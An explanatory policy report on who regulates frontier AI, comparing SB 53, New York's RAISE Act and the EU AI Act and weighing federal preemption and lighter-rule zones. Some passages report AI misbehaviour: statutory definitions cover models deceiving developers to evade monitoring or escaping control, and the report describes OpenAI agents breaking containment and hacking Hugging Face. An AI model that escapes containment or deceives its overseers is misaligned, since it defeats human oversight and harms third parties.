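# Gaps in jurisdiction over frontier AI: preemption, federal enclaves and offshore deployment

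## Who regulates frontier AI, and what counts as a gap in oversight

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. A handful of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Lawmakers usually identify these companies by compute, the work done by the specialized chips and data centers behind a model, measured in arithmetic operations. No single government oversees all frontier AI. Some American states and the European Union have written rules, while the US federal government relies mostly on developers' cooperation. Each rule is limited by a border, a definition or a contract. A company that wanted to run a risky model without oversight would need a place or an activity that no rule covers. People disagree about whether such gaps exist, and about whether closing them would do good or harm.

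### Making rules, judging, enforcing

Jurisdiction is a government's power to make rules for a person, place or activity, to judge disputes about them, and to enforce them. California used the power to make rules in September 2025, when the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) became the first American statute aimed at frontier developers. SB 53 also gives courts disputes to judge, because an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can ask a California superior court for an order against the company. From January 2027, a New York state office can enforce disclosure rules by charging a large developer $1,000 for every day it fails to file a required disclosure.

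A government can hold one of these powers without the others, and this happens most often across a border. New York can write a rule for a company in Singapore that sells to New Yorkers, and a New York judge may well decide that those sales give the court authority over the company. But if the company keeps no money, staff or servers in the United States, the state may never collect on a valid judgment, and the company can keep running the model.

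### One model, several governments

Larkspur, a hypothetical company, has its head office in San Francisco, a rented data center in Texas and $2 billion in annual revenue. It plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations.

During training, Texas regulates the building, its wiring and its water, while California regulates the company. Under California's SB 53, Larkspur becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it begins a training run of that size, and the definition doesn't depend on where the chips are.

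Larkspur's engineers then use the finished model inside the company for months to write code, without releasing it, which is known as internal deployment. SB 53 defines "deploy" more narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, and covers internal use separately. Larkspur must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. If some of the engineers work in Manhattan, the model is also operating partly in New York, and that state's law applies from January. European officials may have little basis to act yet, since the EU's rules depend mainly on whether a model has been put on the European market.

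Next, Larkspur sells access over the internet. California requires a public report on the model at or before release. Customers in New York and Paris give New York State and the EU claims to jurisdiction as well. Paid access is probably the stage with the most overseers, because a company that sells to people in many places has to answer to their governments.

Finally, Larkspur publishes the trained parameters for download, which makes this an open-weight model. It owes California the same kind of report as before. If a stranger abroad downloads the file, removes the safety training and runs the result, that person is not a frontier developer under SB 53, because the definition covers only someone who has personally used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute. Larkspur is still bound by its own safety commitments. The stranger is subject to the criminal law of the place where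 they live, but enforcement depends on whether the police there can find them and choose to act.

### The rules a developer might want to escape

SB 53 is a disclosure law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Its starting date is 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, responds to them, protects unreleased model weights and manages risk from internal use.

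The relevant danger is "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

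The law largely lets each company decide how good its framework has to be. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A developer could therefore comply by publishing a weak plan and following it exactly. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend it as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing fast. They also think California needs to build more capacity to check the claims.

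Developers must report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of incident are reportable. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The other two are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

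SB 53 also bars developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blames late amendments for narrowing the group. An engineer on another team who finds a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves intact.

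New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert, the legislature passed a bill in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, and on 27 March 2026 she signed an amendment that is now the final version. The amendment, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, repealed the original text and replaced it with one modeled closely on California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds and nearly the same definitions. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) mistakenly describes the law as taking effect in November, when registration opened. The codified text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives the effective date as 1 January 2027.

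New York's RAISE Act mostly provides for more supervision than California's law. It requires incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers must file a disclosure statement that names their owners, renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The regulator must also agree to a developer's timetable for reporting on internal use, whereas California lets the developer choose any reasonable timetable. Because the regulator can add reporting requirements by rule, New York's law is easier to tighten than California's. But the RAISE Act exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities and has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general labor law.

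New York is also hiring people to carry out its RAISE Act. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a frontier law too, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. Chip Dispatch reports that the Illinois law takes effect in 2027. As of early December 2026, California's is therefore the only one of the three state laws in force.

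The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies at a lower threshold than the American laws and requires more of providers. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which Article 51 presumes above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives state officials.

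| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act (systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations (presumption) |
| Revenue, for the full duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | No threshold |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
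| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties 2 August 2025; fines 2 August 2026 |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a penalty of 3% of revenue is $600 million, while the maximum penalty for one violation in California is $1 million.

The federal government has no comparable statute. As of 4 November 2026, the sitting Congress had enacted no general rules for private AI systems, according to 張 (2026), *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, a Chinese-language report on the New York law. An executive order of June 2026 instead called for a voluntary framework, under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. However, on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October 2026 analysis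 in Lawfare, a national-security law publication, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Federal officials can therefore stop a release when they choose to, but no statute requires them to review models or requires developers to submit them before release.

### Four kinds of gap

An oversight gap exists when no government both has a rule for a risky AI activity and can enforce it. Such a gap can arise in four ways.

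Some gaps exist because no legislature has written a rule. For example, a small firm could train a model only on virus genomes to design new viruses. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not cover it, because they apply only to models with broad training data and general abilities. Laws against biological weapons would still apply to anyone who built one, but no frontier statute would require the firm to test the model or tell anybody about it. A legislature could close this gap by writing a rule for specialized biological models. California's lawmakers acknowledged a related point in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary.

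A gap can also open when one government overrides another's rule without replacing it. Suppose Congress voided every state frontier AI law for ten years and set no federal rule. A developer could then take down its safety framework. European law would still bind it if it sold in Europe, and people it injured could still sue, provided the act spared ordinary liability law. A federal rule on the same subject would close the gap. None of this has happened, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. California's SB 53 does not create this kind of gap, because it voids city and county rules on catastrophic AI risk adopted since the start of 2025 but supplies a state rule on the same subject.

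A rule can also exist but not cover the place or the activity. For example, a state rule could miss a contractor who runs a model in a laboratory on a military base where the state long ago gave up its lawmaking power. A rule missed an activity in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state found the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold. This is plausible because the law's definitions usually exclude a break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage. Computer-crime law still applied, and so did OpenAI's duty to follow its own framework. Only a duty to report was missing, and an amendment that counted serious intrusions as incidents would add one.

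Last, a rule may apply but be impossible to enforce. The RAISE Act would cover a company on a remote island that sold a powerful model to New Yorkers for cryptocurrency, but the state couldn't collect a fine if the company owned nothing in any country that would honor a New York judgment. Regulators could then only put pressure on others within their reach, such as the cloud provider or the chip supplier. A milder version of this problem exists onshore. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical incidents, but its civil penalties apply only to the large ones, so a developer with $400 million in revenue could hide an incident and face no fine under that act. California's unfair-competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for unlawful business practices, might fill part of this gap, but extending SB 53's own penalties to smaller developers would be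 simpler.

A gap in oversight matters only if the activity is risky and using the gap is practical, so many gaps don't matter. Someone sorting holiday photographs with a small model on a boat may be beyond every frontier AI law, but this gap is unimportant because the activity carries little risk.

How practical it is to move AI work offshore depends heavily on the stage. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a rough guess for recent hardware, then training a model with 10^26 operations takes 30,000 chips a little over three months, which would be hard to hide on an island. Running a finished model takes far less equipment, and copying one takes only a hard drive. At present, moving abroad mostly isn't worth the trouble. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold that left to avoid SB 53 would give up its American staff and suppliers to escape a fine of at most 0.2% of revenue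 per violation. Stricter rules would strengthen the incentive to leave.

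## One national rule, or a national minimum that states may exceed

Whether Congress should preempt, or override, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois depends on how many overseers a developer should have. Congress can set a floor, a national minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, a national standard that they may not exceed. It can also impose a moratorium, which bars states from making or enforcing their own rules for some years, with or without federal rules in their place. A moratorium without federal rules is the option most likely to leave a gap in oversight.

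### The case for one rulebook

A developer trains a model once and sells it in every state, so if California regulates the model itself, its rules affect people in Ohio who had no vote there. Economists often advise leaving each matter to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its policy. State regulation of frontier model training fails that test because the effects reach other states. In a Carnegie Endowment study, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) conclude that the case for federal rules is stronger for model development than for any other part of AI, because it has huge upfront costs and a fairly uniform product.

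In remarks transcribed in Gigafact's *There is no way for AI to develop reasonably and for us*, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, warned of "50 contradictory standards in 50 states" and asked whether Americans wanted Governor Newsom and other Democrats governing AI across the country. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, likewise told Congress that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation" (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*).

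President Trump's December 2025 executive order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), called for "a minimally burdensome national standard—not 50 discordant State ones". Trump complained that different rules in each state make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, that some states force ideological bias into models, and that some regulate beyond their borders. By March 2026 the White House was calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, and wanted states kept out of it. The executive order does, however, exempt child safety, data-center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI from the preemption it asks Congress to pass.

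Cruz also cites the race with China and the example of Europe. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he says that the American and EU economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. He credits technology and shale drilling, and blames Europe's "heavy-handed prior approval" rules for its lack of big technology firms. Even if he is right about Europe, this supports light rules, not uniform ones, because a single federal rule could be as heavy as the EU's.

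Business groups mostly agree with Cruz. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* quotes Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, warning that a patchwork of state laws would "strangle innovation & crush startups". AI developers are less united. OpenAI would prefer a national framework, but its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* promotes "reverse federalism" in the meantime, with states passing matching laws until they amount to a national standard. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that Anthropic has asked courts and Congress to read any preemption narrowly and to settle doubts in the states' favor.

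### The $600 billion estimate

Supporters of preemption can cite an estimate that it would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. The estimate comes from *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), published in November 2025 by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. S&P Global (2025) reported this as the saving from a ten-year pause, but Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, estimated the savings from federal preemption over a ten-year budget window and did not model what, if anything, would replace the state rules.

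The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper contracts. The government spends about $1.3 trillion a decade on consultants, accountants and other professional contractors. Wagener started from a CCIA finding that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive, assumed that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%, and multiplied the two to get a 3% saving.

The other $561 billion is tax revenue. Wagener started from a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise American output by 1.5% by 2035, or roughly $660 billion that year. Federal revenue averages 17.3% of output, so he took that share of each year's extra output and added up the results.

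Wagener's $561 billion tax figure comes from comparing a baseline with no gain from AI to a preemption scenario with the whole gain. It therefore assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy by 2035 if states kept their laws. He claims less in the text, where he writes that most of the benefits would come after the ten-year window, and his procurement figure implies a smaller effect still. If preemption raises adoption by 20%, about a sixth of AI's gain depends on it, and the tax figure falls to about $94 billion. The 20% is a guess, because Wagener cites no measurement of how much state laws slow adoption.

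Six months earlier he had estimated up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). He then revised both parts of the estimate without drawing on evidence about state laws. The procurement saving fell from $65 billion to $39 billion because he used a productivity gain of 15% instead of 25%. The tax gain rose from $204 billion to $561 billion, mainly because he let the yearly boost to output grow over the decade instead of holding it at $120 billion.

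CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive, and these companies would gain from lighter rules. That is a reason to check the arithmetic, but not to dismiss it. Wagener also leaves out any harm that state rules prevent and any cost of obeying a federal replacement. A rival figure has a similar problem. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado's 2024 AI law would eliminate 40,000 jobs in the state and reduce its output by $7 billion. The projection wasn't about frontier models, because the law dealt with AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado replaced the law with a lighter one in May 2026, so the projection will never be tested.

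### The case for keeping the states

On 16 June 2026 more than 200 state legislators wrote to Congress demanding that it remove preemption from a bipartisan House plan. According to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), 104 were Democrats, 98 Republicans and one an independent. A group that evenly split is unlikely to agree on how strictly to regulate AI, but its members all want to decide for themselves and worry that a freeze would keep them from acting while the technology moves quickly.

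Opponents of preemption argue mainly that states can act faster than Congress. Alvarez (2025) gives the example of privacy in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Congress debated a privacy law for years and passed nothing comprehensive, so states wrote their own. She also notes that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist ten years before her report. A ten-year freeze would therefore stop states from responding to developments that legislators can't yet foresee. Encode AI, an advocacy group, made a similar case about deepfake pornography and AI-driven fraud in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

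Alvarez's other main objection is that a moratorium removes protections without replacing them. For frontier AI this is almost literally true, since SB 53 is the only such US law in force and has no federal counterpart. European law would still apply, as would criminal law if the moratorium exempted it, which Alvarez says the 2025 Senate version did not. Federal officials could also still use export controls, as they did against Anthropic in June. But LawAI, a legal research institute, considers such improvised powers a serious problem in themselves, because they weren't designed for frontier AI and the company gets no due process.

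Redundancy is another argument for having state regulators as well as a federal one. Suppose that California, New York and Illinois each have an office that misses half of all violations. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same violation only one time in eight, whereas a single federal office with the same error rate would miss half. Having several overseers also protects against a change of government, since one election can weaken a federal agency but will rarely weaken three states at once.

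Redundancy brings its full benefit only if the states' mistakes are independent. New York's law, with nearly the same definitions as California's, would probably have missed the Hugging Face break-in too. The matching laws that OpenAI favors add more people to do the checking but leave the same gaps in the rules. To get the full benefit, states would have to write different rules, and supporters of uniformity object to those differences.

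Defenders of state authority rarely object to federal rules themselves. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* describes how a coalition of child-safety groups, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, AI safety advocates and Senator Bernie Sanders stopped two preemption attempts in 2025. They united against overriding the states without a strong federal alternative. Alvarez also wants a federal minimum.

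### How Congress treated earlier technologies

Both camps appeal to precedent, and the Carnegie study is the best source for checking their claims. Fu and Phillips-Robins examine how Congress divided power with the states over air travel, nutrition labels, car emissions, genetically modified (GM) food, drugs and medical devices, and nuclear power. The table arranges their cases by when federal rules arrived and adds a few later developments.

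| Case | Federal rules when states lost power | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic, 1958 | Arrived together, under a new federal agency | One national set of flight rules |
| Airline fares and routes, 1978 | Congress was cutting its own controls | Airlines set fares and routes; federal safety rules stayed |
| Car emissions, 1967 | Federal power to set standards dated from 1965 | Two standards, California's and the national one |
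| Nutrition labels, 1990 | Arrived together | States enforce the federal rules but can't change them |
| Medical devices, 1976 | Arrived together | Expert federal review, with complaints that it slows innovation |
| Nuclear safety, from the 1940s | Federal control came first | Federal licenses and resident inspectors, with the same complaints |
| GM food labels, 2016 | Congress ordered a standard, which came later | A weaker label, compulsory only from 2022 |

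Supporters of uniformity are right that Congress has repeatedly taken over the rules for national industries, often after several states had begun to legislate but before their rules were well established. Carmakers fought California's first emissions limits, then accepted them as a special case. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own.

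This history gives much less support to a moratorium on state laws without federal rules to replace them. In most of these cases, federal rules came before preemption or with it. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that, under Supreme Court rulings, Congress cannot forbid state laws in a field unless it also regulates private actors there. The nearest precedent for a moratorium is airline deregulation, when Congress reduced its own control over fares and barred states from regulating them. But a bad fare only costs a passenger money, and federal safety rules stayed in place. A moratorium on state frontier AI laws would remove safety rules.

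GM food labeling shows the risk of overriding state laws before federal duties begin. Vermont's labeling law took effect on 1 July 2016, and President Obama signed a federal law overriding it later that month. Companies did not have to use the federal label until January 2022. The gap of five and a half years did little harm, since most experts saw no added risk in GM food. In frontier AI, a gap that long would exceed the four years since ChatGPT's release. Congress could avoid such a gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

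CCIA prefers another precedent, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which paused state taxes on internet access and, the group says, sped up adoption. Alvarez replies that the act covered one well-defined activity, taxation. She is right that the analogy is weak, because people did not rely on those taxes to protect them from the internet.

But Alvarez's favorite precedent, the Clean Air Act, supports her case less well than she suggests. The law does set a federal minimum that states may exceed for factories and power plants. For cars, however, it bars every state except California from writing its own standards, and California needs a federal waiver. Other states may choose only between the federal standards and California's. The car rules show that Congress can let one state test its own standards without allowing fifty different sets.

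The study gives no method for choosing its cases, which mostly come from fields where Congress did step in. Data-breach notification would be a good counterexample. All fifty states have their own laws on when a company must tell customers about stolen data, no general federal law replaces them, and national companies comply. The study also dates from September 2025, a few weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. Fu and Phillips-Robins thought then that the feared chaos of conflicting state rules had not arrived, and they judged universal preemption unnecessary for now. Three frontier laws have followed, but they conflict little, so the study's test still gives the same answer for frontier AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state bills through June 2026, found that the strictest proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice passed.

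### Where the disagreement lies

Whether there would be a federal rule at all is less disputed now that recent proposals include one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The remaining concern is that a bill could void state laws on signing but leave the federal duties to years of rulemaking, creating a gap in regulation. Readers can check for this by comparing the dates in the bill's text when state laws are voided and when federal duties take effect.

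A harder dispute is whether federal law should be a ceiling on state AI rules or a floor that states may exceed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a plan by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their current bill would stop states from adding new obligations for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan now wants a floor that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

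It can be hard to tell whether a state law is "more protective" than a federal minimum. Suppose the federal rule required yearly outside audits and incident reports within 15 days, and a state required reports within 72 hours but no audits. A court comparing the laws as a whole might find the state law weaker and hold it preempted, while a court comparing them provision by provision would uphold the 72-hour deadline. Congress should specify the provision-by-provision comparison and say who makes it, or courts will spend years working it out.

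Supporters of a single national rule reply that a national minimum would still let California govern everyone. That objection depends on whether developers delay or change products nationwide because of one state's rule. So far, SB 53's main effect outside California has been to provide information, because people in Ohio can also read the safety frameworks that developers publish for California. The objection would be much stronger if a state began blocking releases.

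The national side has a good enforcement plan but very little money for it. The June version of the House plan would have relied on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, proposed authorizing $100 million a year for CAISI, nearly seven times its current $15 million, with special powers to hire technical experts at higher pay. But authorizing money doesn't provide it, and a later Congress could appropriate far less. The White House framework avoids creating a new rulemaking agency, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports. Before giving up state enforcement, skeptics should want to see CAISI's actual budget, its staff and a first completed investigation. Nutrition labels offer a better compromise than either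 camp usually proposes, because every state attorney general can enforce a single set of federal rules. Developers would face one set of duties, and enforcement would not depend solely on a federal office that might be timid.

When the two sides argue about cost, they are often talking about different laws. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 and 131 enacted laws, but most state AI laws concern particular uses, such as sexual deepfakes or election advertising, and some set up study groups or fund research. A start-up may well struggle to comply with several state laws on AI in hiring, but the frontier laws will rarely apply to it because it doesn't train models near their compute threshold.

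For companies that do meet them, the relevant cost is what each additional state adds. Say that Larkspur spends $4 million a year complying with SB 53 and another $400,000 adapting the same documents for New York. The patchwork costs it $400,000, because it would spend the $4 million anyway under a federal rule of similar strength. None of the estimates above includes these figures, which developers could publish for each law. Costs would rise sharply if two states made demands that no single model or document could satisfy. One real example of such a conflict between frontier laws would support preemption more strongly than the $600 billion figure.

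## Places with lighter rules: escape routes, useful experiments, or neither

A developer that dislikes its local rules can lobby to change them or look for a place with lighter ones. Lawyers call the second option regulatory arbitrage. The lighter place might be a rival country or a special zone, where a government applies different rules from those in the surrounding area. It might also be a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which selected firms test products for a limited time under supervision, sometimes with rules waived. Critics think such places let companies escape regulation and also lead to weaker rules elsewhere. Supporters think they are an easy way to find out which rules are worth having. Skeptics doubt that they matter much, because a company's existing legal obligations still apply wherever it puts its computers.

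### Deregulating for fear of a rival

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article about rival countries rather than zones, makes the most developed case against lighter rules. It describes a belief that Abiri calls the Regulation Sacrifice, which holds that in a race to build the most capable AI, an extra month of speed does more for national security than any safety rule, so governments should win first and regulate afterwards. Each government that acts on this belief gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Trump repealed Biden's AI order in the name of American leadership, and China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the final version of its 2023 rules on generative AI. The fear of falling behind also weakens international agreements. Abiri notes that the governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 made no binding commitment except to meet again.

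The belief makes sense only if three assumptions hold, and Abiri rejects all of them.

One assumption is that a country can keep the lead it gains. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. Models leak, researchers change jobs, and catching up gets cheaper every year. User votes are a poor guide to dangerous capabilities, though, and a lead of a few months matters more if AI speeds up the research that extends it. Abiri answers this objection by arguing that early rules on nuclear and chemical weapons gave lasting advantages to the countries that obeyed them. The comparison is weak because those weapons didn't help design their own successors.

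The industry's warnings of flight also assume that safety rules slow companies down enough to matter, which Abiri disputes. OpenAI has told the US government that regulatory arbitrage will move AI development to places with little oversight. In a survey by Tech Nation, a British start-up network, 43% of founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Abiri replies that China, the supposed beneficiary, also regulates AI, and that its regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months. Following the legal scholar Anu Bradford, he blames Europe's weak technology sector mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration. He also argues that good rules save time and attract investment. Financial start-ups that completed testing in the UK regulator's sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, and the median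 American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process.

He concedes that bad rules do real harm. By his figures, the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's response to the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share. He is therefore claiming only that some rules don't drive companies away, which is easier to defend than claiming that none do. His favorable evidence is also weaker than it looks. The UK regulator chose which start-ups to admit, so their success may show mostly that it chose well. American drug reviews sped up partly because drug companies began paying fees to fund reviewers. None of his examples is an AI developer that had a good offer from elsewhere and stayed.

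The remaining assumption is that being first makes a country safer. Abiri argues that a leader without safeguards hands dangerous capabilities to hostile states and criminals a few months later: first cyberattacks and disinformation, then help with biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. He writes that the weights of Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days, but the March 2023 news report he cites is about the original LLaMA. Meta published the Llama 3 weights itself. The earlier leak still illustrates his point.

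If, as Abiri argues, leads last only months and good rules barely slow development, a government gains nothing by deregulating even when its rival does, and it can keep its own rules without waiting for a treaty. People often describe such races instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government gains by deregulating no matter what its rival does, so only a binding agreement can stop them. If good rules slow development more than Abiri thinks, governments need the treaty.

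A special zone could exert the same pressure on a smaller scale. Suppose a zone in Utah offered Larkspur, the hypothetical San Francisco developer, an exemption from reporting incidents. Even if Larkspur stayed in California, its lobbyists could mention the offer whenever a legislator there proposed something stricter. OpenAI's chief executive said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if regulation became too burdensome. It stayed, but lawmakers still had to decide how seriously to take him. Legislatures can weaken such threats by basing their rules on where a company sells, as the EU mostly does, because moving the head office then changes little.

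### What the experiments would relax

Supporters of zones and sandboxes reply that nobody knows in advance which rules are worth having. Tom Bell, a law professor at Chapman University who is helping to design zones on federal land, calls them "small safely-contained experiments in governance" in Bloomberg Law's *‘Freedom Cities’ Push on Public Land Gains Viability Under Trump* (2025). The proposals differ greatly in which rules they would relax.

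| Proposal | Rules it would relax | Who would decide | Law that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDBOX Act | Federal agencies' rules and guidance | Agencies, then the White House science office on appeal | Federal statutes, state law, customers' lawsuits |
| Freedom Cities, think-tank plan | Environmental reviews, local zoning, some health, transport and aviation rules | A White House task force for sites, agency heads for waivers | Most other federal law |
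| Freedom Cities, draft bill | Nearly all federal environmental, labor and health-care law, the tax code, most state law | The secretaries of Commerce, Treasury and the Interior | Other federal law, including criminal law |
| Special compute zones | Mainly permits for data centers and their power supply | The government that creates the zone | Rules on the models themselves |
| EU sandboxes | Almost none | National authorities | The AI Act |

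Senator Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text as *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025). Under the bill, a company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to waive particular federal rules. OSTP would have 14 days to pass the request to the agencies responsible, and each agency would have 90 days to decide, with one possible 30-day extension. If an agency missed the deadline, OSTP's director would presume that it had no objection. If an agency refused, the company could appeal to the director, who could approve the waiver anyway. Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for ten years in all. The director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken the waiver's terms.

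The director could also apply for waivers without any company asking, and other firms could then use them. Kraus (2026) points out in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* that the director would rule on the appeal if an agency refused. Kraus lists some rules that business groups already want relaxed: the duty to tell people why a lender refused them credit, 2011 guidance on how banks use quantitative models, and transport rules that assume a human driver.

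None of those is about frontier models. The bill would do very little for frontier AI now, because there are almost no federal rules to waive and SB 53 is a state law. It would become a problem if Congress also voided the state frontier laws and told a federal office to write replacements. The replacements would be agency rules, so a developer could ask to have them waived for up to ten years, and neither California nor the federal office could stop the waiver if OSTP's director approved it. Only duties that Congress had written into the statute itself would be exempt from waiver. Congress could close that gap with one sentence excluding catastrophic-risk rules from the program.

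The bill's test for granting waivers also suits everyday harms better than rare disasters. Agencies would weigh benefits against health and safety risks, which the bill defines as those "likely" to cause injury, death or a substantial effect on someone's health. A one-in-a-thousand risk that a model helps someone release a pathogen doesn't meet that definition, though most people would want an agency to consider it.

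In Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*, the advocacy group Public Citizen objects to waivers that take effect when an agency misses a deadline, and to OSTP's power to overrule refusals. Cruz responds in the same article that a sandbox "is not a free pass". Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (September 2026) criticizes the bill as a vehicle for broad deregulation. The CLARITY Act, a Senate bill on cryptocurrency, includes a narrower version called "AI Innovation Labs", which would let firms test AI under lighter oversight. PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reports that a coalition of 78 organizations asked senators in August to remove the labs.

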